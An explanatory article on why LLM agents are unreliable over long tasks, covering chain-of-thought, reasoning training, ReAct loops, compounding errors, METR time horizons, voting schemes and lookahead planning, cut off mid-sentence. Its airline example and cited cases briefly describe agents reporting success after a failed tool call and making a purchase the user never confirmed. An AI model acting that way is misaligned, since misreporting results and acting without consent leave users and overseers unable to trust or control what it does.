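# Brittle reasoning and planning in LLM agents, and why chain-of-thought does not guarantee robustness

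## How a language-model agent reasons, plans and acts

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, running in a loop in which it chooses actions and receives their results. The actions are usually tool calls, such as a database query, a web search or a command on a computer. The model itself produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, executes the calls and keeps a record of what happened. Agents now write software and handle customer requests, and some run unattended for hours. But they are brittle. An agent may fail a task it completed a minute earlier, or one early mistake may ruin a long task.

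### Text, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on text that is now one token longer. The probability of a whole passage x₁ … xₙ is therefore a product,

P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

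in which every factor depends on all the tokens before it. The model can go on to write a correction, but it cannot take a token back, so an early mistake stays in the input for everything that follows.

The software picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to choose something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, but this does not make an agent repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model offered the setting, and outcomes differed between runs. They point to rounding in the arithmetic, which varies with things like server load and can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

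Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited it by including a few worked examples in the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted for only the answer, but after an example that showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the method more than doubled the score of the largest models they tried, while small models gained nothing.

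The product above shows the mechanism. Once the model has written the 3, it can use it as input for the next step, so one hard step becomes two easy ones. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations. A model that wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no content, did about as well as one that answered directly. So did a model that wrote its reasoning after the answer. Chain-of-thought seems to help because the right intermediate words are there before the model answers. Words that are almost right often don't help. Of 50 wrong answers that the team read by hand, 46% came from chains that were correct apart from a minor slip.

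### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

A plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can produce the same behaviour without examples. Either way, the prompt only draws out a style of writing the model has already learned, without changing its parameters. Developers of reasoning models, by contrast, train them to write long chains-of-thought.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how to train a model to reason with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model writes 16 answers to each question. The program compares each final result with the known one, or runs test cases if the answer is code, and adds a reward for following the required format. Each answer i, with reward rᵢ, then receives an "advantage"

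Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises or lowers each answer's probability accordingly. Over 10,400 such steps, a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and rework earlier steps without being directly taught to.

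That is a large gain in ability, but DeepSeek-AI deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself, hypothesizing that human patterns of thought might hold the model back. Because the advantage applies to a whole answer, training reinforces a chain in which two mistakes cancel out as much as one with no mistakes. The training therefore gives good reason to expect more correct answers on problems with checkable results, but less reason to expect every written step to be sound.

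### The thought-action-observation loop

A model that only reasons cannot observe or change the world, so it can only guess today's fare for a plane ticket. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines reasoning with acting by enlarging the agent's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language. An action from A, such as a search, goes to the environment and returns an observation. An action from L is a thought, which doesn't affect the environment or return an observation but is added to the context, the text that the model reads at its next step. Each cycle consists of a thought, an action and an observation, after which the scaffold calls the model again with the longer context.

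ReAct's early results were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct got 27.4% right, compared with 29.4% for reasoning alone. On a fact-checking test, ReAct led by 60.9% to 56.3%. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failures of each method and found invented facts or reasoning behind 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and a frequent one was getting stuck repeating the same thought and action.

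There is also some doubt about how much the thoughts themselves contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the gains on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the test problem. Substituting synonyms was enough to disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but a weaker one to the loop as a way of organising an agent. The loop has outlasted the prompts, and Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) describe it in *Beyond the Leaderboard* as still the dominant scaffold.

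### Changing a flight

A customer might ask an airline's customer-service agent to move their flight a day later. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents in a simulated airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a written policy. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. Other tickets can be moved to new flights if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. The booking below is made up but follows these rules.

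| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the booking | Calls the reservation look-up | Economy, New York to Seattle, 20 May, $180 | The customer has two bookings and the agent opens the other one |
| 2. Look up the fare | Searches flights for 21 May | A 14:00 flight at $95 basic economy, $220 economy, $410 business | The agent takes the price from the wrong cabin |
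| 3. Check the rules | Writes a thought: economy may change, same route, $40 to pay | Nothing | The agent skips the check or misremembers the rule |
| 4. Ask the customer | Sends the new flight, the $40 and the card it will charge | A yes | The agent treats a question about window seats as consent |
| 5. Change the flight and charge the card | Calls the update tool | The new booking record | The call names the wrong card, or the agent repeats it after a time-out |
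| 6. Confirm | Sends the new time and the amount | The conversation ends | Step 5 returned an error and the agent reports success |

Step 3 is more important than it looks because the airline's update tool does not enforce the rules on flight changes. If the ticket were basic economy, the tool would accept the forbidden change, so only the agent's own check could prevent it. The customer may well notice a wrong fare at step 4, but a mistake discovered at step 5 comes to light after the money has moved. Agents can also act without confirmation outside simulations. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase that the user had not confirmed.

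Yao and colleagues read 36 failed conversations from the benchmark's retail half, all by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. In 55% of them, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or the customer the wrong information. In 25% it broke or misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it left part of the request undone. When they removed the rulebook, success fell only from 61% to 57% in retail, where common sense covers most of the policy, but from 33% to 11% at the airline. Those scores are out of date, but the weakness at step 5 has persisted. Across the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, though the newest models commit far fewer violations overall.

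### Planning first, reviewing afterwards

The ReAct agent decides on one action at a time. An alternative is to write the whole plan at the start. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) did this for single questions by instructing the model to "devise a plan" and then carry it out. Later scaffolds hand the finished plan to an executor that takes the steps in order. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a step-by-step agent adapts to what it finds, but it doesn't look far ahead and rereads the entire history at every call. A plan-first agent costs less to run, but its plan can fail early. If step 2 shows no seats on 21 May, the agent has to plan again before it can continue. The guide suggests a hybrid that makes a coarse plan and runs a ReAct loop inside each part of it.

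An agent does not always follow the plan in its context. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models write a plan and then work through it in an ordinary ReAct loop. They counted a run as faithful if its actions matched all the checkable steps in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 12% and 68% of runs passed, and runs with long plans passed much less often than those with short ones. Leaving a bad plan can be sensible, but success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92% when the scaffold enforced the plan's structure, and success on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 36% to 44%. Part of the ALFWorld gain may have come from the best executor trying several plans and keeping the most promising result.

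Other designs add a review at the end. In the best-known early version, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent writes itself a lesson after a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. Adding this step makes a plan-act-reflect loop. The review is of limited use for the flight change, because a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer. Yao and colleagues made this point when they left such methods out of τ-bench.

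### Success once, success usually, success under change

The horizon of a task is the smallest number of dependent steps it requires. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define it by the actions an ideal agent would take, so a simple job still has a short horizon if an agent needs 50 attempts at it. By their count, buying headphones under a price limit takes eight actions. The flight change takes six steps, if the rule check counts as one.

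The state is everything that determines what can happen next, including the booking, the seats left, the balance on the card and what the customer really wants. The agent never sees all of it, only a record in its context built up from tool results and messages. That record becomes outdated if someone else buys the last seat between steps 2 and 5.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent succeeds, as distinct from its average success rate. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of flight changes correctly, but one always fails on bookings with two passengers and the other fails at random. The airline can send two-passenger bookings to a person, but it cannot predict which bookings the second agent will get wrong. Robustness means keeping the same success rate when wording, tools or conditions change in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a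 customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They treat robustness as part of reliability, but a separate term is useful because an agent can succeed every time with one phrasing and fail with another.

Whether an agent can change a flight is really three questions. The first is whether it can ever do so, which a single successful run settles. The second is how often it succeeds, which takes many runs of the same task to estimate. The result can look very different depending on whether the airline needs at least one success or success every time. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.8, at least one of five runs will succeed 99.97% of the time, but all five will succeed only 33% of the time. The third question is whether the agent still succeeds when the customer rephrases the request or the fare search lists its columns in a new order, which identical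 runs cannot show, however many there are.

In late 2026, language-model agents can often complete long technical tasks, but their reliability is much less settled. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over two years of releases, with barely any on GAIA, a test of general assistance tasks. METR is more hopeful about the trend. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it expects the length of tasks that agents can complete at high success rates to grow much as it has at 50% and 80%, but acknowledges that it would need many more tasks to measure the 99% level accurately.

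## How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks give an agent many chances to fail. Suppose a task has H dependent steps, each building on the one before, and nothing repairs a mistake. The agent then succeeds only if it gets every step right, and the probability of that is a product:

P(success) = P(step 1 right) · P(step 2 right | step 1 right) · … · P(step H right | all earlier steps right).

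If every factor equals the same step accuracy p, this becomes

P(success) = p^H.

At a step accuracy of 99%, an agent completes the six steps of the flight change 94% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps with 90% probability, it needs a step accuracy of p = 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task an agent can complete with probability s, H = ln s / ln p, where p is its accuracy on each step. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the optimistic conclusion that a gain of less than one percentage point on a benchmark of short questions can let an agent complete tasks ten times as long, even though it looks like slowing progress.

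### Errors that get repaired

In the formula, every mistake is fatal. If the agent instead catches and fixes a fraction r of its mistakes before they affect the next step, an error rate of e per step falls to e(1 − r). With e = 1% and r = 90%, the remaining rate is 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Checking this good has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. This calculation assumes that checking never spoils a correct step. If the same check also spoiled one correct step in a hundred, success would be about 33%, slightly lower than with no checking.

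Agents can also repair errors later. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. If at each step the agent leaves the track with probability e and returns with probability r, the share of time it spends on track approaches r/(r + e). For e = 1% and r = 10%, that share levels off at about 91% instead of declining exponentially as the task gets longer. Whether an agent behaves like this depends a good deal on the task. An agent can often fix a bug in a program an hour later, but a charge to the wrong card affects the customer before the agent can correct it. Recovery seems to matter in practice. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, METR attributes the growth in the length of tasks that agents can finish mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

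The compounding formula also underlies a well-known argument against language models. Since 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called models that generate one token at a time "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. With e = 1%, half of all answers would have gone wrong by about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The proposed explanation is that the model learned from text written by people, so a mistake no person would make leaves it with unfamiliar input, which makes its next prediction worse. The post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* includes a chess example in which a model writes that a queen was captured when it was not, continues as if it had been, and ends up making nonsensical moves.

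The algebra is correct, but Miranda lists three assumptions it depends on: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun acknowledges the independence assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes "assuming independence of errors" from his slides, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proved a more formal version of the argument for tasks such as long multiplication, but their proof for repeated independent operations also assumes independent errors.

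Tokens also differ in how much they matter. Writing "2 pm" instead of "14:00" does no harm, but a wrong digit in a booking number may ruin the task. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that reliability depends on a small number of these key tokens, which grows more slowly than the length of the text. The objection is plausible, but they assemble it from other people's findings and have not fitted it to data.

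The most direct reply is that a model can notice and correct its own wrong answer, as reasoning models often do, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. One defender of LeCun's view made the subtler claim that any mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of human writing makes generated text exponentially less typical of human writing as it gets longer. That is true, but the post's author replied that a text needs to make sense, even if a person probably wouldn't have written it. LeCun's formula therefore does not show that long generation is hopeless. How fast success declines depends on how often models err and how often they recover, and both have to be measured.

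### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution by giving the model the knowledge and the plan it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan is a sequence of these words, and at each turn the model gets one, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 12 and the new word stands for −30, the right answer is −18.

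The first tests covered openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step. The models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so a constant per-step accuracy p does not describe them well.

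The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the team rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then scored whether the model added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was correct. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training that rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, since a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

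Self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it makes recovery harder but cannot lower the chance of a flawless run. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the average error rate at step t as q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate after an error-free history and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q is 0.1% and c is 0.02, the rate grows to 0.7% by step 100. The formula only illustrates how a small influence builds up, and the paper does not fit it to any model.

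The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before each answer, which stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove it. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right rather than continue the text, or the models may benefit from working out each turn afresh, because they do not see their earlier reasoning. The second explanation fits their finding that models without thinking also improved when the scaffold showed them only the last few turns.

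Another test gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If step accuracy were constant, the Claude and GPT-5 results would correspond to about 99.95% and 99.99% per step, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points would make the list five times as long.

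The models are from 2025, so the step counts are out of date. The task is also much simpler than agent work, with one correct action at each step and no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, typically an agent repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong in these runs is partly subjective.

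### Which part of the work fails

Pai and Xian (2026) ran a longer and stricter test in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length string of digits and letters. The calculation takes 196 dependent tool calls, and the model must carry four large numbers from one call to the next without changing a digit. At 99% accuracy per step, it would succeed 14% of the time. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) got it exactly right, which corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.75%. But another 71 sessions, some of them aborted during development, never produced an answer, and many of these stopped or began looping within the first 24 calls.

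The model succeeded when its own earlier reasoning stayed in its context, but failed on the same input when the scaffold removed that reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but in a task that requires less information from earlier steps. In their adding task, the model needs only the last total, while in the MD5 task it must also know which round it is in and which number belongs in which position. Starting fresh at every step is probably safe only if the context still contains everything the model needs for the next step.

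Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured errors separately for three parts of a long task. In runs of 400 steps, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to number each incoming record, do a small sum and report whether it had seen the record's code before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in the sums stayed roughly level, but errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. In some of these, the model missed a code it had seen long before. In others, it reported a new code as a repeat, and these false alarms rose from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second. A single figure for step accuracy would hide that the model was getting worse at recognising duplicates while its numbering stayed perfect.

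The perfect counter was also fragile. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs. In a separate test, Serval made one number in the model's history ten too high, and the model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the true count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

Newer models also do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for working three-dimensional scenes in which one event must set off the next. It reports that by 13 steps GPT-6 Astra had fallen to roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences, and so had Fable 5.1 when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which suggests that the software around the model causes part of the decline. The longer sequences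 may also be harder at each step, so these figures do not isolate the effect of compounding errors as the adding task does.

### Failure rates on longer tasks

Real tasks rarely come divided into countable steps. METR instead measures a task by the time it takes skilled humans, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed its results with the statistics of survival. The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given success so far. Ord's proposal was that an agent's hazard rate is constant. If T is its 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then its success rate on a task of length t is

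S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This is the same formula as p^H, with minutes in place of steps. T works like the half-life of a radioactive material, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

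In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate for agents as well. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

This is Ord's original model when k = 1, but when k is below 1 the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found it convincing that every AI model had a k below 1. k was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Agents' k had changed little over the years, and their progress came from a lower hazard rate at every task length.

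The falling hazard rate across METR's tasks does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The data record whether agents finished tasks of different lengths, not when a run went wrong. As Ord pointed out in 2025, a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. The average hazard is 27.5% in the first hour and only about 7% in the sixth, though the hazard for each kind of task stays the same. The falling hazard rate is therefore compatible with the rising error rates that Sinha and colleagues found within a run.

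Jacob Hilton reads the length of a task as a sign of its difficulty. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and the hardest may decide the outcome. In Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the task draws n random numbers for the difficulty of its subtasks and the agent draws m for its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. All m + n numbers are equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of success is m/(m + n). If n is proportional to the length of the task, then

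S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/T).

METR fits a similar curve in which the steepness can vary. Hilton's account predicts a steepness of 1, and the fitted values ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 for the models and was 0.56 for humans. That is reasonable support for such a simple idea. Hilton concedes that the account leaves out failures on easier subtasks, just as a constant hazard leaves out recovery. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model the agent as facing subtasks of varying difficulty one after another, and called the constant hazard a first approximation that a better model would eventually beat.

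For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the three formulas give the following.

| Model | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 7 minutes | 2 h 35 min | 12.5% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 25 seconds | 1 h 13 min | 26% |
| Hilton, steepness 1 | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 25% |

The Weibull curve and Hilton's nearly agree about a 24-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about twelve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. The fits agree closely in the middle, where agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because the data constrain the curve most there. Close to 99%, there are very few failures to learn from. If the true failure rate is 1%, 300 runs produce about three failures, a result compatible with a true rate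 anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. With so few failures, a single task with a faulty scoring rule could change the estimate.

It is also unsafe to take the Weibull formula literally for very short tasks. With the human value of k, a person with an eight-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of a third of a second. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. An eight-hour 50% horizon is therefore little help to someone who needs 99% reliability and must decide whether the agent can work alone for 25 seconds or for seven minutes.

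### A million steps without a mistake

One way to finish a very long task is to make mistakes at each step extremely rare. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. If each move has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance of completing all of them without an error is about 1 in 10^456.

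Their system, MAKER, makes separate model calls for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. It never sees the rest of the history, so there is no long record to confuse it and no string of old mistakes to imitate. For each move the scaffold collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

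1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

To win, a wrong answer has to get k votes ahead by chance, and each extra vote required multiplies the odds against that. With k = 3, an error rate of 1 in 100 becomes about 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in a billion. The team used k = 3 with gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training, and the system made every move correctly. The required k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long needs only a slightly larger k. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares the design to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair it, but notes that the two are similar in structure, not in mechanism.

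The size of the subtasks matters as much as the voting. If each call made 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of the answers would have every move right, and collecting enough matching answers would take far more calls. The expected amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. With one step per call, it grows only slightly faster than the task's length.

Voting corrects only mistakes that the calls do not share. If p is below one half and the wrong answers agree, more votes make the wrong result more likely. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that mistakes clustered on some moves, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of trying to repair them, which reduced the number of moves on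 which the first two votes were both wrong. Very long answers had an error rate of around 10%, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

This may also explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on their adding task. Their voters all continued from the same growing history, so a misleading history could lead all of them to a wrong answer, whereas MAKER gives its voters only the current state. Pai and Xian found something similar in their strictest test, where a second model did the arithmetic for each tool call and three-way votes corrected most of its mistakes. The great majority of the remaining failures came from the first model carrying the wrong numbers forward, a step that had no vote to correct it.

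The Towers of Hanoi suits this remedy unusually well. A short description of the disks contains everything needed to choose the next move, every state has one correct move under the given strategy, and the scaffold can check whether two answers match exactly. Voting also has to finish before the action takes effect, which is easy in a puzzle. In the flight change, several calls could vote on the fare before the agent charges the card, which would probably catch a price read from the wrong cabin. Voting would help less if an ambiguous policy led most calls to the same wrong answer, or if the customer had never said which of two bookings to change.

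MAKER also received its strategy in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight (coming up with ideas and plans), and they tested only execution. In their early experiments, models that divided up a task themselves did well at multiplying large numbers. It is still unclear how many important tasks can be divided into steps this small, and whether a model can find those steps at a reasonable cost.

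## Why choosing the best-looking next step is not planning

In many tasks, whether a step is right depends on where it leads. An agent can follow the most promising link or make the most obvious edit and reach a dead end three steps later. Calculations based on step accuracy leave this out because they count each step as right or wrong at the moment the agent takes it.

In January 2026, the developers of FLARE, a planning method for agents, argued that such failures come from the way agents choose actions, even when each piece of reasoning is sound. In their account, a step-by-step agent such as ReAct follows a greedy policy, a rule that always takes the action with the highest immediate score:

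chosen action = the a that maximises û(s, a),

where s is the current state and û is the local score. In a language model the score is usually implicit, and amounts to how good an action looks given the context. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly describes step-by-step web agents as searching one level deep. It likens plan-first agents to depth-first search, which follows a single path down before trying another.

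### A good price on the wrong flight

Suppose an agent must get a customer from New York to Seattle with one connection, buying one non-refundable ticket at a time. It gives the first flight up to 10 points for price and departure time, and getting to Seattle is worth another 10.

| First flight to | Score now | Onward seat to Seattle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 9 | None | 9 |
| Dallas | 8 | None | 8 |
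| Denver | 5 | Yes, worth 10 | 15 |

A greedy agent buys the Chicago ticket and strands the customer. Beam search keeps several partial plans and, after each step, discards all but the B plans with the highest scores so far. With B = 2, it keeps Chicago and Dallas and drops Denver before the scores include the onward seat. With B = 3, it would keep Denver, but one more bad connection scoring above 5 would push Denver out again. Lookahead means judging an action by simulating what would follow from it. One step of lookahead is enough here, because the agent checks the onward flights before buying, and Denver wins by 15 to 9.

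Looking one step ahead can fail in the same way if the problem appears later. If all three cities had seats to Seattle, but the flights from Chicago and Dallas landed too late for the customer's ferry, the agent would have to look two steps ahead. It would not need to look ahead at all if it scored each first flight by the total it leads to, because greedy choice would then pick Denver. Greedy choice fails when the score leaves out the future, so a model that has learned to recognise dead ends could choose one step at a time and still do well.

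### Three propositions and their assumptions

The FLARE paper turns the example into three propositions about deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same result. Let R be the total reward of a run and M be any positive number.

The first proposition is that for any task of at least two steps, there is an environment in which

R(best run) − R(greedy run) = M.

The proof needs only two actions, a and b, with û(a) > û(b) and a reward M that only b leads to. M can be arbitrarily large, so the loss has no upper limit. The proof assumes that the agent chooses by û alone and that û ranks the two actions wrongly.

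The same holds for beam search of any fixed width B, if the beam ranks partial plans only by the local scores they have collected. Here the environment has B + 1 decoys that score 1 and one good action that scores 0, so the decoys fill the beam.

According to the third proposition, one step of lookahead is strictly better than greedy choice. In the first environment, the lookahead agent scores each action by adding its reward to that of the best action after it, which gives 0 for a and M for b. To do this, the agent has to know where each action leads and what rewards are available there. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the greedy agent is given a misleading score while the lookahead agent uses the true rewards.

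Lookahead has its own worst case. If an agent counts only the rewards of the next k steps in a task of H steps, there are environments where it loses at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 13 and k = 2, that is four of the largest rewards. In each of these proofs, the environment exists to defeat one particular policy. How often real agents meet such environments is a question for experiments.

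### Traps in a knowledge graph

The main FLARE experiments used knowledge graphs, databases in which relations such as "directed by" connect people, places and things. To find the country where a film's director was born, an agent moves from the film to the director, then to the director's birthplace and its country. For each question, the agent received a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer, and it could see every available move, so missing facts could not explain a failure.

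The experiments compared four ways of choosing moves in two existing agent frameworks, with four models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. Beam search kept eight paths, and plain lookahead went two steps deep. The accuracy figures below are averages over models and frameworks, and the last three columns are averages over the three question sets.

| Strategy | Correct, CWQ | Correct, WebQSP | Correct, GrailQA | Fell into a trap at step 1 | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
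|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

A trap is a first move that ranks near the top on local score but cuts off the answer or makes the path to it much longer, while another move still leads to it. Traps were identified from the graph alone, without running any agent. On GrailQA, the hardest dataset in this respect, the single-step agent fell into a trap 58.7% of the time and recovered from 4.8% of its errors, where an error means leaving every optimal path. FLARE fell into a trap 20.9% of the time and recovered from 27.8% of its errors. The single-step agent's accuracy also fell sharply as questions required more steps, and beam search only delayed the decline.

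Beam search entered more traps than greedy choice but answered more questions correctly. Keeping eight high-scoring paths fills the beam with moves that look good, as the second proposition would suggest, but the extra paths seem to help the search recover later.

The trap rates were probably measured on harder questions than the accuracy figures were. On WebQSP, 51.8% of single-step runs fell into a trap and only 6.1% of runs recovered from an error. If these rates applied to the questions used to measure accuracy, accuracy could not exceed about 51%, but even the weakest model got 74% right. The trap rates are still useful for comparing strategies, but they do not show that half of all ordinary questions begin with a trap.

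### What FLARE does

FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that estimates how good a move is by simulating many continuations. FLARE goes through four stages before every real action.

1. It simulates. A language model proposes up to eight actions, and FLARE follows one of them, then another from the resulting state, to a depth of three. The environment's true rules determine where each action leads.
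2. It scores the outcome. A language model compares whole simulated paths and rates them, instead of rating single steps.
3. It passes the values back. Each action receives the average score of the simulated paths that went through it, so a dead end at step three lowers the value of the step that led there.
4. It commits to one action. After 16 simulations FLARE takes the first action with the highest average, observes the result and plans again from there.

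To decide which branch to simulate next, it picks the action with the highest

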